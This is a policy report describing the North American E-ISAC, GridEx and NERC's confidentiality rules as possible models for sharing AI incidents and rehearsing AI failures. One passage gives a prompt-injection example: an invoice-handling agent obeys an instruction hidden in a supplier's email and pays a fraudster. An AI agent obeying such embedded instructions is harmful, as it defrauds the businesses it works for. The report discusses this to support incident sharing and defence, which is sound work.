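# The Electricity ISAC and GridEx as models for sharing AI incidents and rehearsing AI failures

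## What the E-ISAC and GridEx are

North American power companies use the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) to warn one another about cyber and physical threats. The centre collects and analyses their reports, circulates the results, and keeps watch around the clock. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit regulator, has operated it since 1999. Every two years since 2011, the E-ISAC has run GridEx, an exercise in which hundreds of organisations rehearse responding to and recovering from a coordinated attack on the grid. The eighth GridEx took place in November 2025.

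Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly depend on the same few systems, much as power companies depend on one grid. These companies could therefore use the E-ISAC and GridEx as models for sharing news of incidents and practising for failures.

### Why trouble at one power company concerns the others

Most North American power companies connect to one of a few very large networks. Electricity flows along every available path, so when a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, whoever owns them. If that overloads another line, protective equipment disconnects it too and the load shifts again, which engineers call a cascade. On 14 August 2003, heavily loaded lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected, while a software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room. About 50 million people in eight US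 states and Ontario lost power, most of them customers of other companies. An attacker who opened the right switches at one utility could in principle start the same sequence.

Weather can strain many companies at once without causing a cascade. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought long cold, snow and ice to the eastern two-thirds of the United States. Ice and falling trees damaged local lines and cut power to about one million people, and some people died in the storm, but the high-voltage grid held, and its operators never had to cut customers off to save it. They declared 26 energy emergency alerts in eleven days, two of them at the highest level. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's president called the storm a near miss, meaning that it could have harmed the high-voltage grid but did not. He thought a larger, colder or longer storm might have ended differently, and NERC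 and its partners were preparing a full review even though the grid had stayed up.

Power companies also buy from the same suppliers. Recent security alerts from NERC have covered the SolarWinds incident, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software, and a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a vast range of programs. Both could expose a company that had made no mistake of its own. The US regulator is also worried about hardware. The global supply chain gives attackers growing opportunities to plant counterfeit code or malicious software in equipment and so gain remote access, according to *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

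The grid's security rules class some computer systems as "low impact" because the loss of any one would do little damage. But if many scattered systems share a weakness, an attacker could take them over and use them together. To guard against this, FERC, the federal agency that oversees NERC, approved tighter rules for low-impact systems in March 2026, including checks on the identity of remote users (FERC, 2026).

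Sometimes the common factor is the intruder. *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), a statement by the E-ISAC's chief executive to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, describes thousands of North Korean operatives who apply for remote technology jobs across North America under invented identities, using deepfakes and other AI tools. These jobs tend to come with high-level access to company networks. The E-ISAC has circulated many of the false identities, along with technical traces of the operatives' activity, and members have reported receiving applications from them. A utility that recognises a name can reject the applicant before giving him access to its network.

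According to the same testimony, no cyberattack is known to have cut off power to customers in North America, though physical attacks have caused local outages. The case for sharing cyber warnings therefore rests on intrusions that stopped short of an outage and on what engineers have learned from ordinary faults about how outages spread. Nobody can directly observe prevented blackouts, so a count of them cannot support the case.

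### NERC, FERC and the CIP standards

NERC began in 1968 as a voluntary industry council, after a 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It now writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, monitors the grid, trains personnel and assesses future risks. Its area covers the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of Baja California in Mexico, and the grid serves nearly 400 million people across this area. Six regional bodies help it check compliance. Enforcement staff at NERC and these bodies audit companies against the standards and pursue penalties. The most unusual feature of the arrangement is that the E-ISAC is part of the same organisation as enforcement staff.

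The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is an independent US agency that regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale electricity sales. After the 2003 blackout, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards mandatory and put FERC in charge of overseeing them. NERC drafts a standard, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. FERC lists retail sales and failures of local distribution equipment among the matters outside its responsibility, and state commissions handle many of these. The lines that Fern's ice brought down were mostly local distribution lines.

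The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are NERC's mandatory rules on cyber and physical security. A company must first sort its computer systems by how much their loss or misuse could affect the grid. It must then control electronic and physical access to them, install software fixes, guard against malware, train staff, and plan for incidents and recovery. Other requirements cover the physical protection of critical substations and control centres, and risks from suppliers. FERC and NERC revise the rules as technology changes. *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, a FERC order of 19 March 2026, approved 11 modified CIP standards and 22 new or modified definitions.

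Revising the standards takes time, however. In September 2024 FERC proposed that NERC close gaps in the standards on supply-chain risk. A year later it adopted a final rule, which took effect on 24 November 2025 and gave NERC 18 months from that date to submit new or modified standards. The deadline is therefore in May 2027, more than two and a half years after the proposal, and FERC must still approve the standards before any company has to comply. That pace may be reasonable for fixed obligations that bind a whole industry, but it is too slow to help against an intruder who is already at work. Ball likewise argues that standards need the support of shared threat information, and he notes that the E-ISAC often holds emergency calls for the industry within hours of a major event.

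### How the E-ISAC began, and who pays for it

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body through which companies in one sector exchange security information. The idea dates from 1998, when the White House published Presidential Decision Directive 63 on the protection of critical infrastructure. According to NDISAC, the defence industry's own ISAC, the directive required the federal agency leading on each sector to find a coordinator who could represent the industry's view. The directive also proposed the ISAC, which NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, describes as a private-sector body that would gather information on threats, weaknesses and intrusions, analyse it, sanitise it and pass it on to industry. Sanitising a report means removing details that could identify or embarrass the company behind it, or help an attacker. From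 the start, the designers expected companies to want some protection in return for what they disclosed.

NERC set up the electricity industry's centre in 1999, at the request of the US energy secretary. It was an obvious host because it already brought the power companies together on reliability. Similarly, in early 2000 an existing coordinating centre became the telecommunications industry's ISAC. In 2002 NERC told the US Senate that it had close working relations with the infrastructure-protection centre of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Energy's emergency operations centre. It credited this long cooperation for the industry's rapid response to the attacks of September 2001.

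In 1999 NERC's reliability standards were still voluntary, and it had no legal power to fine a company that told it about a security lapse. It gained that power only with the 2005 law, after the sharing had begun. This history matters to anyone copying the design, because nobody chose an enforcement agency as the best place for candid reports. Since gaining the power to impose penalties, NERC has had to keep voluntary reports away from its enforcement staff.

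The E-ISAC has grown slowly in recent years. NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024) put its membership at about 1,800 power companies, government bodies and partners in other sectors. In December 2025, Ball reported more than 1,900 member and partner organisations and said the membership represented more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. A separate programme for suppliers had 22 members, including equipment makers and security firms whose products are common across the industry. The share of meters measures customers served, so a few very large utilities account for much of it and many small ones for little. Neither the membership count nor the share of meters shows how many members ever submit a report rather than only read those from others.

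The E-ISAC is a division of NERC and gets most of its money through it. NERC charges the industry yearly fees, called assessments, based on how much electricity customers use, and utilities ultimately recover these fees from those customers. NERC's trustees approve the budget and FERC must then accept it, as it did for 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*. The E-ISAC therefore doesn't have to persuade members to fund it each year, and utilities help pay for it whether or not they share information.

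NERC's assessments are rising fast enough to draw complaints. In comments on its draft 2027 budget, the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups calculated that assessments would reach $153 million by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. NERC plans increases of 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029, which implies about $114 million for 2026. The money pays for standards, enforcement and grid monitoring as well as the E-ISAC. The three groups did not oppose higher spending as such, but they asked NERC to show what each major investment would improve and to look for duplication in cybersecurity, where federal agencies also pay for threat intelligence and AI security work. The request is fair, but an information-sharing body will find it hard to show improvements because its successes are mostly incidents that do not happen.

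Some federal money supplements the assessments. The Department of Energy has spent about $3 million a year to bring smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal companies, into the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). The E-ISAC manages this program, which analyses network data from sensors at participating energy companies. Many of the smaller utilities could not afford to take part alone, though some supply military sites in remote areas.

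### Why the comparison with AI arises

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A deployer is a company that runs a model in a product or business process, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers or a hospital that uses one to draft letters. One company can be both. Deployers increasingly use models as AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as operating software or making purchases, with little supervision. Few developers train leading models because doing so is very expensive. As a result, a great many businesses run agents built on a small number of models.

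This can lead to correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. Suppose that three companies use unrelated systems, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If the companies all rely on a single model that fails on one day in a hundred, and have no substitute, they will all fail on one day in a hundred. Each company is as reliable as before, but all three are ten thousand times as likely to fail on the same day.

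A shared model also makes one company's bad experience useful to others. Suppose an agent that handles invoices obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's email and sends a payment to a fraudster. Other firms whose agents run on the same model may be vulnerable to the same trick. The first firm could warn them, but it has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and fear of lawsuits or the regulator. Power companies had similar reasons. Sharing reports would also help when a developer's update makes a model worse at some task. Every deployer that takes the update inherits the fault, but each sees only its own errors and may spend days looking for the cause in its own software. Someone comparing reports from ten deployers would find it sooner.

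AI companies resemble power companies more in their reliance on shared software than in their physical connections. They depend on a few common suppliers, but they have no equivalent of the grid's single physical network, which gave utilities a reason to coordinate long before anyone worried about hackers. A failed agent at one bank does not automatically push its load onto another bank, although customers leaving one developer's service during an outage could overload a rival's. The E-ISAC and GridEx are relevant to two problems that follow from depending on the same suppliers. The first is whether developers and deployers could tell each other about incidents and near misses early and frankly enough for the warnings to be useful. The second is whether they could rehearse a failure that affects many of them at once before a real one happens.

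## How a threat report travels through the E-ISAC

Suppose a security analyst at a power company notices that someone has used a retired engineer's password to log in to the gateway that staff use to reach the company's network from home. The session lasted four minutes, and she sees no sign that anything was taken. It might have been an intruder testing a stolen password, or the engineer's old laptop reconnecting automatically. She doesn't have to report it. If she tells the E-ISAC, some details will be removed and some context added before her report reaches another company.

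### How reports arrive

According to the E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide*, members should call the 24-hour watch team about active incidents and anything urgent. For routine incidents and questions, they can email or post on the portal, the E-ISAC's secure website for members. They can leave their company's name off a portal post, but the E-ISAC generally knows who sent a report. NERC told FERC in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) that most voluntary reports include the company's identity or the location of its equipment. This helps the E-ISAC's staff, who can call back with questions.

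Members can also share information without writing up each event. Some companies exchange technical data with the E-ISAC automatically. Others send a spreadsheet every week or month listing physical incidents at their sites, such as cut fences, stolen equipment, drones over substations and gunfire. A report of one copper wire theft is of little use to other companies, but with data from many companies, the E-ISAC can tell a utility whether thefts at its substations are unusually frequent or whether a tactic is spreading from one area to another.

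For a cyber incident, the E-ISAC first asks for indicators of compromise. These are traces that other companies can search for in their own records, such as the network address an intruder used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It also asks how the intruder got in, what they did next, when it happened, which systems they touched, who they might be and whether the company has called the police. Reports of physical incidents should cover the type and location of the equipment, the damage, any loss of power and the suspected motive.

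The analyst with the suspicious login can supply only a time, a network address and the account name. That is enough to report, because the E-ISAC asks members to send what they know as early as possible and add to it later. A full investigation could take her weeks, and in that time whoever was behind the login could try stolen passwords at dozens of other companies. If an old laptop turns out to have caused the login, the E-ISAC has lost about an hour of someone's time. Early reports also let the E-ISAC combine weak signals. Three companies might each dismiss a four-minute login, but an E-ISAC analyst who sees the same address in all three reports has good reason to suspect an intruder.

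Many early reports will be false alarms. If the E-ISAC forwarded them all, members would soon stop reading them. Asking for incomplete reports therefore makes sense only if the E-ISAC has enough staff to check them before it warns anyone.

### CRISP and its sensors

All of these routes depend on somebody noticing suspicious activity, which a careful intruder tries to hide. CRISP, the sensor program that the E-ISAC manages with the Department of Energy, partly addresses this problem. Participating companies install devices that collect data from their business computer networks. Analysts search the combined data for known attackers and new patterns, with help from the department's national laboratories and from government intelligence that utilities could not get themselves.

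Once a company joins CRISP, its data flow automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an event is serious enough to report or too embarrassing to share. The company still owns the data and can question the analysts directly about what they find. Electricity, oil and natural gas companies can join for a fee. In December 2025, Ball said participants served more than 90% of US electricity customers. As with the E-ISAC's membership, large utilities account for much of that figure.

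The E-ISAC describes CRISP as monitoring participants' IT networks, meaning office systems such as email and file storage. Separate systems control breakers and turbines. Attackers often enter through office systems, so monitoring those systems can give early warning, but an intruder who reached the control systems another way might never appear in CRISP data.

### From one company's report to a shared warning

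Before the E-ISAC circulates a report widely, its staff remove anything that identifies the company, unless the company has explicitly agreed to be named. They may also have to make the location less specific, since "a 500-kilovolt substation outside a desert city" could describe only one or two places. Each deletion helps protect the company that sent the report but makes the report a little less useful to everyone else. The login report would lose very little, because other companies need the address, the make of gateway and the fact that the intruder used a retired employee's account, but they don't need to know whose account it was. Only a few NERC staff outside the E-ISAC are allowed to see a report with the names still attached.

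E-ISAC analysts then compare the report with others and with CRISP data. They also search the CRISP data for intruders nobody has reported, and Ball says these searches have found gaps in companies' defences. Outside partners can provide more information, including the finance industry's ISAC, a Danish centre that monitors critical infrastructure, and commercial security firms. The analysts may learn that a bank saw the same address a week earlier, or that a security firm has linked it to a criminal gang.

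Governments sometimes know more, but much of what they know is secret. The Department of Energy has set up the Energy Threat Analysis Center, where officials and people from the energy industry exchange information about threats in both classified and unclassified meetings. Intelligence officers may know that a foreign group is interested in a certain device without knowing what the device does in a substation. An engineer can tell them how serious its failure would be. The center was still a pilot in late 2025, and Ball was asking Congress to authorise it.

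Finally, a warning needs a label showing how far recipients may pass it on. The E-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels common in computer security. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the current version, which has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it directly, such as the people on a call |
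| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other power companies, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The source of the information chooses the label, and recipients must ask the source before sharing it more widely than the label allows. A strict label makes companies more willing to report but leaves fewer people able to act. If the E-ISAC marked its warning about the gateway amber, another utility could tell its own network staff to check for old accounts, but it would need permission to tell the gateway's manufacturer. TLP has no legal force of its own, so a company that ignores a label mainly risks receiving less information in future.

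### The warnings members receive

Most warnings appear as bulletins on the portal, where members can read them when they have time. A large utility might have a team that reads them every morning. At a small one, the person responsible for security may also run the billing system and check the portal once a week.

Members can also receive warnings through an automated feed, the Electricity Sector Security Information eXchange (ESSIX). It sends bulletins and indicators of compromise in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. If a bulletin lists a hostile network address, a company that takes the feed can set its software to search for or block the address without anyone retyping it. This saves time, but the addresses are useful only while the attacker keeps using them. Attackers can easily change addresses, and they may use ones that belong to innocent people.

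The E-ISAC has two faster tools for emergencies. It can issue an All-Points Bulletin, which warns the whole industry and calls for immediate action, or hold a conference call under its Critical Broadcast Program. A call also lets people ask questions, which helps in the first hours, when nobody has a complete account. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) required NERC to change its rules so that FERC receives every All-Points Bulletin no later than the industry does.

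NERC also issues its own alerts, which cover equipment and planning problems as well as security. *NERC Alert*, a web page from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies, describes three levels. A Level 1 alert, or Industry Advisory, is for information only and needs no response. A Level 2 alert, or Recommendation to Industry, recommends specific action, and recipients must respond. A Level 3 alert, or Essential Action, sets out steps that NERC considers essential to the grid's reliability. NERC's trustees must approve it before it is issued, and recipients must respond.

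NERC sends an alert first to the person who handles compliance at each company. According to NERC's *Who else will get this alert?*, this person must acknowledge Level 2 and Level 3 alerts and report back on them, and forward Level 1 alerts where necessary. Other contacts the company has registered, such as a shared mailbox for its engineers, receive a copy so that they can start work. NERC generally sends all the copies within an hour. A company that registers no extra contacts relies on its compliance officer to recognise an urgent technical problem and find the right engineer.

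### Why companies must answer some alerts

A voluntary report to the E-ISAC can lead to an alert that companies have to answer. The obligation comes from NERC's Rules of Procedure, which apply to every company on NERC's register of owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it has ever shared anything with the E-ISAC. If the suspicious login eventually led to a Level 2 alert about remote access, a registered company that had never sent in a report would have to reply, just as the analyst's company would. An E-ISAC member outside the register, such as a software supplier, would not have to reply.

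The reply also differs in content from a voluntary report, which can reveal a new threat. NERC asks what the company has done about a problem that the alert describes. The analyst's company could answer that it has closed all its retired employees' accounts without mentioning that anyone ever used one. NERC learns from the replies how many companies have dealt with the problem.

NERC has used alerts in this way for a security problem. In 2023 it ordered companies to provide data on who could reach important grid equipment remotely from other countries. Their answers confirmed that more people outside the United States had authorised access, some of it for controlling equipment as well as monitoring and maintaining it. NERC followed up with a Level 2 alert, according to *Recommendation to Industry on NERC Level 2 Alert* from MRO, the regional body for the middle of the continent. Companies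 had authorised the access themselves, so none had an incident to report, and the risk became clear only when NERC combined their answers.

A recent Level 3 alert shows how much pressure NERC can apply without issuing a penalty. It concerned data centres, including those that train AI models, rather than an attack. Since 2022 NERC had studied several cases of large computing sites unexpectedly disconnecting from the grid. A sudden fall in demand can unbalance a grid, as can a sudden loss of supply. NERC issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025, and the replies showed that power companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites. The trustees cited those replies when they approved a Level 3 alert on 16 April 2026, according to the minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). It was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to *Proposed “Computational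 Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Climate Solutions Law.

NERC issued its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on 4 May. Companies had one week to acknowledge it and until 3 August to report on their progress with seven actions, such as testing how a data centre responds to changes in voltage. They had to reply even if they had done nothing, but the actions were voluntary, and NERC could penalise inaction only if it also broke an existing standard. NERC would then combine the US replies into an anonymised report for FERC, showing how common inaction was.

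The Level 3 alert was the most forceful warning but also one of the slowest. It came nearly eight months after the Level 2 alert, and companies then had three months to report. Like a new standard, such an alert comes too late for a break-in already under way. An All-Points Bulletin or an emergency call is much faster, but the E-ISAC would not find out how many companies had acted on it.

### Volt Typhoon

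The E-ISAC's best-documented early warning concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that has been active since mid-2021 and targets American critical infrastructure, including energy. According to Ball, the group mainly wants to keep long-term access to networks so that it could disrupt them in future, and is less interested in stealing data quickly. CRISP began reporting on the group to the Department of Energy and participating companies in October 2022, about seven months before Microsoft and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the campaign public in May 2023.

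Volt Typhoon is hard to spot. It often gets in through publicly known flaws in equipment that companies have not yet updated. It routes its traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices, so a connection can look like an employee working from home. Once inside, it relies heavily on tools already installed on the victim's computers, a technique called living off the land. Antivirus software looks mainly for malicious programs, so it may find nothing. The group also schedules tasks or changes system settings to keep its access.

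A list of hostile addresses would have been of limited use against such a group, because the addresses belonged to ordinary households and businesses and the group could switch to others. A description of its methods would have been more valuable. Even without knowing that the intruders were Chinese, a utility that had this description in October 2022 could have updated its routers and other internet-facing equipment, looked for scheduled tasks that nobody recognised, and checked for administrator activity at strange hours. It could also have asked CRISP's analysts whether its own network data contained anything similar.

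Ball told Congress that the early reporting enabled the industry to take "proactive mitigations". He did not say how many companies acted on the warning, found the group in their networks or removed it. He also did not say how detailed the first reports were, or when companies outside CRISP first heard about the activity. The E-ISAC passes CRISP findings to other members through the portal, but a version posted there in April 2023 would have given them a head start of only a few weeks. Ball was also asking Congress to fund the expansion of CRISP, so he had a reason to choose a favourable example.

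The dates show only that CRISP noticed an important campaign and warned its participants about it well before the public announcement. That is an achievement for a program meant to detect intruders who leave few traces. However, the group had by then been active for more than a year, though not necessarily at power companies all that time. Whether the seven months made the grid safer depends on what the utilities did with them, and Ball's testimony leaves that open.

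### How much members report, and what they get back

The E-ISAC publishes little that outsiders could use to judge how much its members share with it. When NERC (2025) announced the E-ISAC's video review of 2024, it did not state how many reports members had sent.

Figures for compulsory reports are easier to find but cover very little. NERC received one report of a qualifying cyber incident under the mandatory reporting standard in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). Reporting is voluntary for most of what the E-ISAC wants to hear about, including a four-minute login with a retired engineer's password.

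Even a published total of voluntary reports would be hard to interpret. A phone call about one suspicious login and a monthly spreadsheet of 200 thefts could each count as one report, or the spreadsheet could count as 200. If ten large utilities joined the spreadsheet program, the total might double without any company becoming more candid about cyber intrusions. The number of different companies that reported a cyber incident during the year would be more informative, especially alongside the number of warnings that resulted.

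Members who never report anything can still read the portal, take the ESSIX feed and join emergency calls. They receive CRISP findings even if they have no sensors. They can also benefit from VISOR, through which E-ISAC staff use public search tools to look for members' systems that are exposed to the internet. If the staff find a serious weakness, such as an out-of-date gateway, they check it and send the company advice.

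This tempts companies to read reports but never submit them. A company that reports an incident takes on the work and the risk of embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. Its NERC fees are the same whether or not it reports. The E-ISAC accounted for 37.9% of NERC's main funding in 2021, according to FERC.

The E-ISAC encourages sharing by giving contributors extra help. Companies that regularly send spreadsheets of physical incidents get a comparison with their peers and an assessment of their own risks. In the E-ISAC's own guide for members, one participant credits this analysis with a significant reduction in incidents, but the quotation includes no figures. CRISP participants get analysis of their own networks and access to some classified information. The E-ISAC can analyse a company's incidents or network traffic only if the company shares that data.

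These rewards mostly go to companies that supply data month after month. The analyst with the suspicious login would get less, mainly advice and perhaps word that two other companies had seen the same address. That could be very valuable if the intruder was real and she had nobody else to ask. A large utility with its own investigators would gain less from reporting the same login, though its information might be just as useful to everyone else.

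## How reports are kept from NERC's enforcement staff

A company that tells the E-ISAC about an intrusion may be admitting that it broke a CIP standard. The standards require companies to cancel a departing employee's access promptly. The analyst who saw a login with a retired engineer's password would, by reporting it, reveal that her company had left his account open. The E-ISAC is a division of NERC, whose enforcement staff can pursue penalties. NERC and its regional bodies had imposed hundreds of penalties every year since the late 2000s, and several recent ones had run to millions of dollars, according to *FERC Directs NERC to Amend Its Sanctions Guidelines by July 21 2020* (2020), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry.

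### The ban on passing on violations

In February 2012, NERC's managers asked its trustees to approve a policy that gave E-ISAC staff no part in enforcement and barred them from telling enforcement staff, directly or indirectly, about possible violations they learned of through their work. The managers feared that companies would not report suspicious events if the E-ISAC might refer the companies to enforcement staff. Their proposal, in NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012), named no company that had held back reports.

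The managers pointed out that NERC had other ways to find violations. Companies report some themselves and certify their own compliance, and enforcement staff carry out audits and investigations. The ban therefore hinders enforcement less. Many of the reports it keeps from enforcement staff would not exist without it, because a company that expects a penalty will often tell nobody. Enforcement staff do lose the reports that companies would have made even without the ban.

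The 2012 draft restrained only the E-ISAC's staff, so an enforcement officer could still have asked an E-ISAC analyst about a particular utility and left it to her to refuse. The final policy, which the trustees adopted on 8 March 2013 according to NERC's *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center Code of Conduct*, also restrains enforcement staff. E-ISAC staff may not pass on possible violations, and enforcement staff may not obtain or seek information about them from E-ISAC staff, so an officer who asks breaks the rules even if the analyst says nothing.

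The draft also made an exception for emergencies. If the grid faced an imminent threat, for example because a utility had left a control system open to attackers and was refusing to disconnect it, E-ISAC staff could talk to anyone they needed to, including the utility's senior managers. If that failed, they had to refer the matter to NERC's general counsel, who would decide what to do. The draft did not bar the general counsel from bringing in enforcement staff. The Code of Conduct restates the two bans but does not mention this exception.

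### What counts as Protected Information

The Code of Conduct sets the rules for carrying out the policy. Its central term is Protected Information, which the 2020 version defines as information that someone reports voluntarily to help the E-ISAC spot emerging threats and does not report to any other part of NERC. The information can come from companies outside NERC's register and can concern equipment outside the high-voltage grid, so a small utility that runs only local lines gets the same protection as a large one.

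The code restricts more than the 2013 policy does. E-ISAC staff may not give Protected Information to colleagues elsewhere in NERC, apart from a few permitted recipients, even if it reveals no violation. This makes the rule easier to follow, because an analyst does not have to work out whether a forgotten account breaches a CIP standard before deciding whether she can mention it to someone in another department.

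The code excludes five kinds of information:

- anything that a NERC standard, or a government's law, rule or order, obliges a company to report
- reports on the Department of Energy's emergency form, OE-417, reports under NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004, and information that companies must supply under three FERC orders
- information that companies volunteer to NERC's Event Analysis program, which studies the causes of disturbances on the grid
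- anything that comes to light through compliance monitoring, whether the company or an auditor finds it
- information that is already public, or that the company gives to another NERC department at the same time

A company might not expect the exclusion for Event Analysis, because the information in it is voluntary too. Under the version of the process that NERC put to its trustees in 2012, a company that lost all monitoring and control of its equipment for half an hour would draft a short report within five business days, giving the sequence of events and any known causes. A cyberattack can cause such a loss. The code would protect an engineer who explained the loss candidly to the E-ISAC, but not if she gave the same explanation to the Event Analysis program.

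Another sentence in the code removes the protection from anything a company also reports "to the government". Read literally, a utility that gives the same facts to the E-ISAC and the FBI loses the code's protection for them. This is awkward because the E-ISAC asks companies reporting an incident whether they have contacted law enforcement. NERC's general confidentiality rules would still cover the facts, and the 2013 policy would still bar E-ISAC staff from passing on a possible violation. But a cautious company lawyer might advise waiting before contacting the E-ISAC or the FBI, and an active intruder could do more damage during the delay.

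### Who may see a report

The code distinguishes between attributed and unattributed reports. An attributed report identifies the company that sent it, another company, or the specific location of equipment at risk. An unattributed report contains none of these details, either because the sender left them out or because E-ISAC staff removed them. The table combines the code's rules with the explanation NERC gave FERC in June 2020.

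| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| E-ISAC staff | All reports |
| NERC's chief executive | Attributed reports, in order to oversee the E-ISAC |
| NERC's general counsel | Attributed reports, only in order to give NERC legal advice |
| Anyone the reporting company has approved in advance | Attributed reports |
| Anyone authorised under policies of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council | Attributed reports |
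| NERC's grid-monitoring department | Unattributed reports |
| NERC staff who work on standards | Anonymised analysis that combines reports, and mandatory cyber incident reports |
| Enforcement staff | No Protected Information |

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council brings together industry leaders and works with the government on security. Its place in the table gives the industry some control over who sees companies' names. The council also set up an advisory committee that helps the E-ISAC develop its policies on confidential information, although NERC's trustees make the final decisions about how the centre runs.

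The grid-monitoring department also administers NERC's alerts and has no enforcement duties. The E-ISAC's head, or an appointee, decides which unattributed reports to share with it. The department can therefore learn from a voluntary report that intruders are using a certain flaw, and prepare an alert about it, without knowing which company they attacked.

### Locks, logs and discipline

E-ISAC staff work in an operations room that opens only with a key card. They keep the keys to cabinets of sensitive documents in a safe, and only they know the combination. The head of the E-ISAC has a separately locked office. The centre's computer systems require separate user names and passwords, which only E-ISAC staff and designated IT staff have. Companies can log in to the portal, but with more limited access.

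NERC cannot restrict the system to its users alone, because IT staff have to maintain it. The code therefore binds every NERC employee who receives Protected Information, whatever their job. Every employee must also take training on the code each year and sign a statement that they have read and understood it. This includes enforcement staff, who need to know what they are not allowed to ask.

The head of the E-ISAC or a deputy must keep an electronic log of every attributed report, or part of one, that goes outside the centre. If a utility's name later reached someone who should not have it, an investigator could check who had received it legitimately. The log would help less if the name had leaked through a casual remark, which nobody would record. The code does not require NERC to publish the log or to show a company the entries about its own reports.

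An oversight team monitors how well the rules work. Under the 2020 version, it had five members: NERC's chief executive, its general counsel, its director of internal audit, and the officers in charge of the E-ISAC and the grid-monitoring department. All of them worked for NERC, and none represented the companies whose reports they were protecting. The team was also meant to use its regular meetings to check whether the grid-monitoring department was getting useful information from the E-ISAC, so it had to consider the drawbacks of secrecy as well as the risk of leaks.

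The general counsel investigates suspected breaches of the code. Employees who break it must tell the general counsel immediately, and NERC forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a breach in good faith. Under the 2020 version, employees could lose their jobs for deliberately breaking the code or knowingly failing to report that they had broken it. It set no punishment for careless breaches, such as sending an attributed report to the wrong mailing list.

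### How the code has changed

NERC adopted the code on 16 May 2014, 14 months after the trustees' policy, and revised it on 11 March 2015, on 2 September 2020 and in 2023. The code's history doesn't include reasons for the 2015 and 2020 revisions. The 2020 revision made little difference to what the code protects. It repeats almost word for word the earlier definition of Protected Information, which NERC had quoted to FERC that June.

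The 2023 revision extended the code to the regional bodies, which often employ the people who audit utilities. The 2020 version already barred the regional bodies' enforcement staff from seeking Protected Information, but the yearly training, the duty to admit a breach and the threat of dismissal applied only to NERC's own employees. The code therefore set no penalty for a regional auditor who asked for a report. The 2023 revision also enlarged the oversight team and widened the grounds for discipline.

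### FERC's questions about the standards

Companies worry that too much information will leave the E-ISAC, but in 2020 FERC was more concerned that too little might reach the people who write NERC's standards. On 23 January it accepted NERC's five-yearly review of its own performance but ordered NERC to explain how the E-ISAC decides what to share with the rest of NERC. It also asked what NERC does with the information and how NERC decides whether to use it in developing standards. FERC stressed that it was not asking to see any specific information companies had submitted.

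In its reply of 1 June, NERC said that staff who work on standards may not see Protected Information, even with the names removed. They can read E-ISAC reports that combine information from many sources, such as an analysis of trends, as long as the reports do not identify an incident at a particular company. They can also consult E-ISAC staff as experts and read the cyber incident reports that companies must file under the CIP-008 standard. NERC promised quarterly meetings between the two departments and regular reviews in which specialists would search permitted E-ISAC information for threats that the standards did not cover.

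Suppose E-ISAC analysts notice from six companies' reports that intruders keep getting in through one kind of remote-access device that the standards barely mention. The analysts can describe this pattern to the people who write the standards, but cannot give them the reports. The standards writers may then propose a new requirement, but they would have to judge how serious the gap was without knowing how big the companies were or how they had set up the device. Those details may determine whether a new rule would have helped.

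FERC accepted most of the reply in January 2021. It said the E-ISAC was well placed to discover threats that new or modified standards could address. But it was unsure how far the code would restrict the promised search for gaps, and it gave NERC 120 days to describe the process. NERC filed its answer on 19 May 2021, the last day allowed, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's note *NERC Submits Compliance Filing on 5-Year Order* (2021).

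FERC was right to press the point. Using reports to improve the standards is different from using them to punish the companies that sent them, and a sector that learns of a weakness but cannot change its rules to address it may keep suffering from it. Companies still have some reason to be wary. A report that leads to a new standard can create years of extra work for the company that sent it and for all the others, and enforcement staff will later audit that company against the standard.

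### An intruder on an unpatched server

Suppose a software maker releases a patch to fix a security flaw in the server that runs the electronic door locks at a utility's control centre. The CIP standards require the utility to track such patches and either install them or put another safeguard in place, but its staff overlook this one. Three months later, they find that an intruder has used the flaw to break into the server. The intruder has got no further, and we can assume the incident is not serious enough for a mandatory report.

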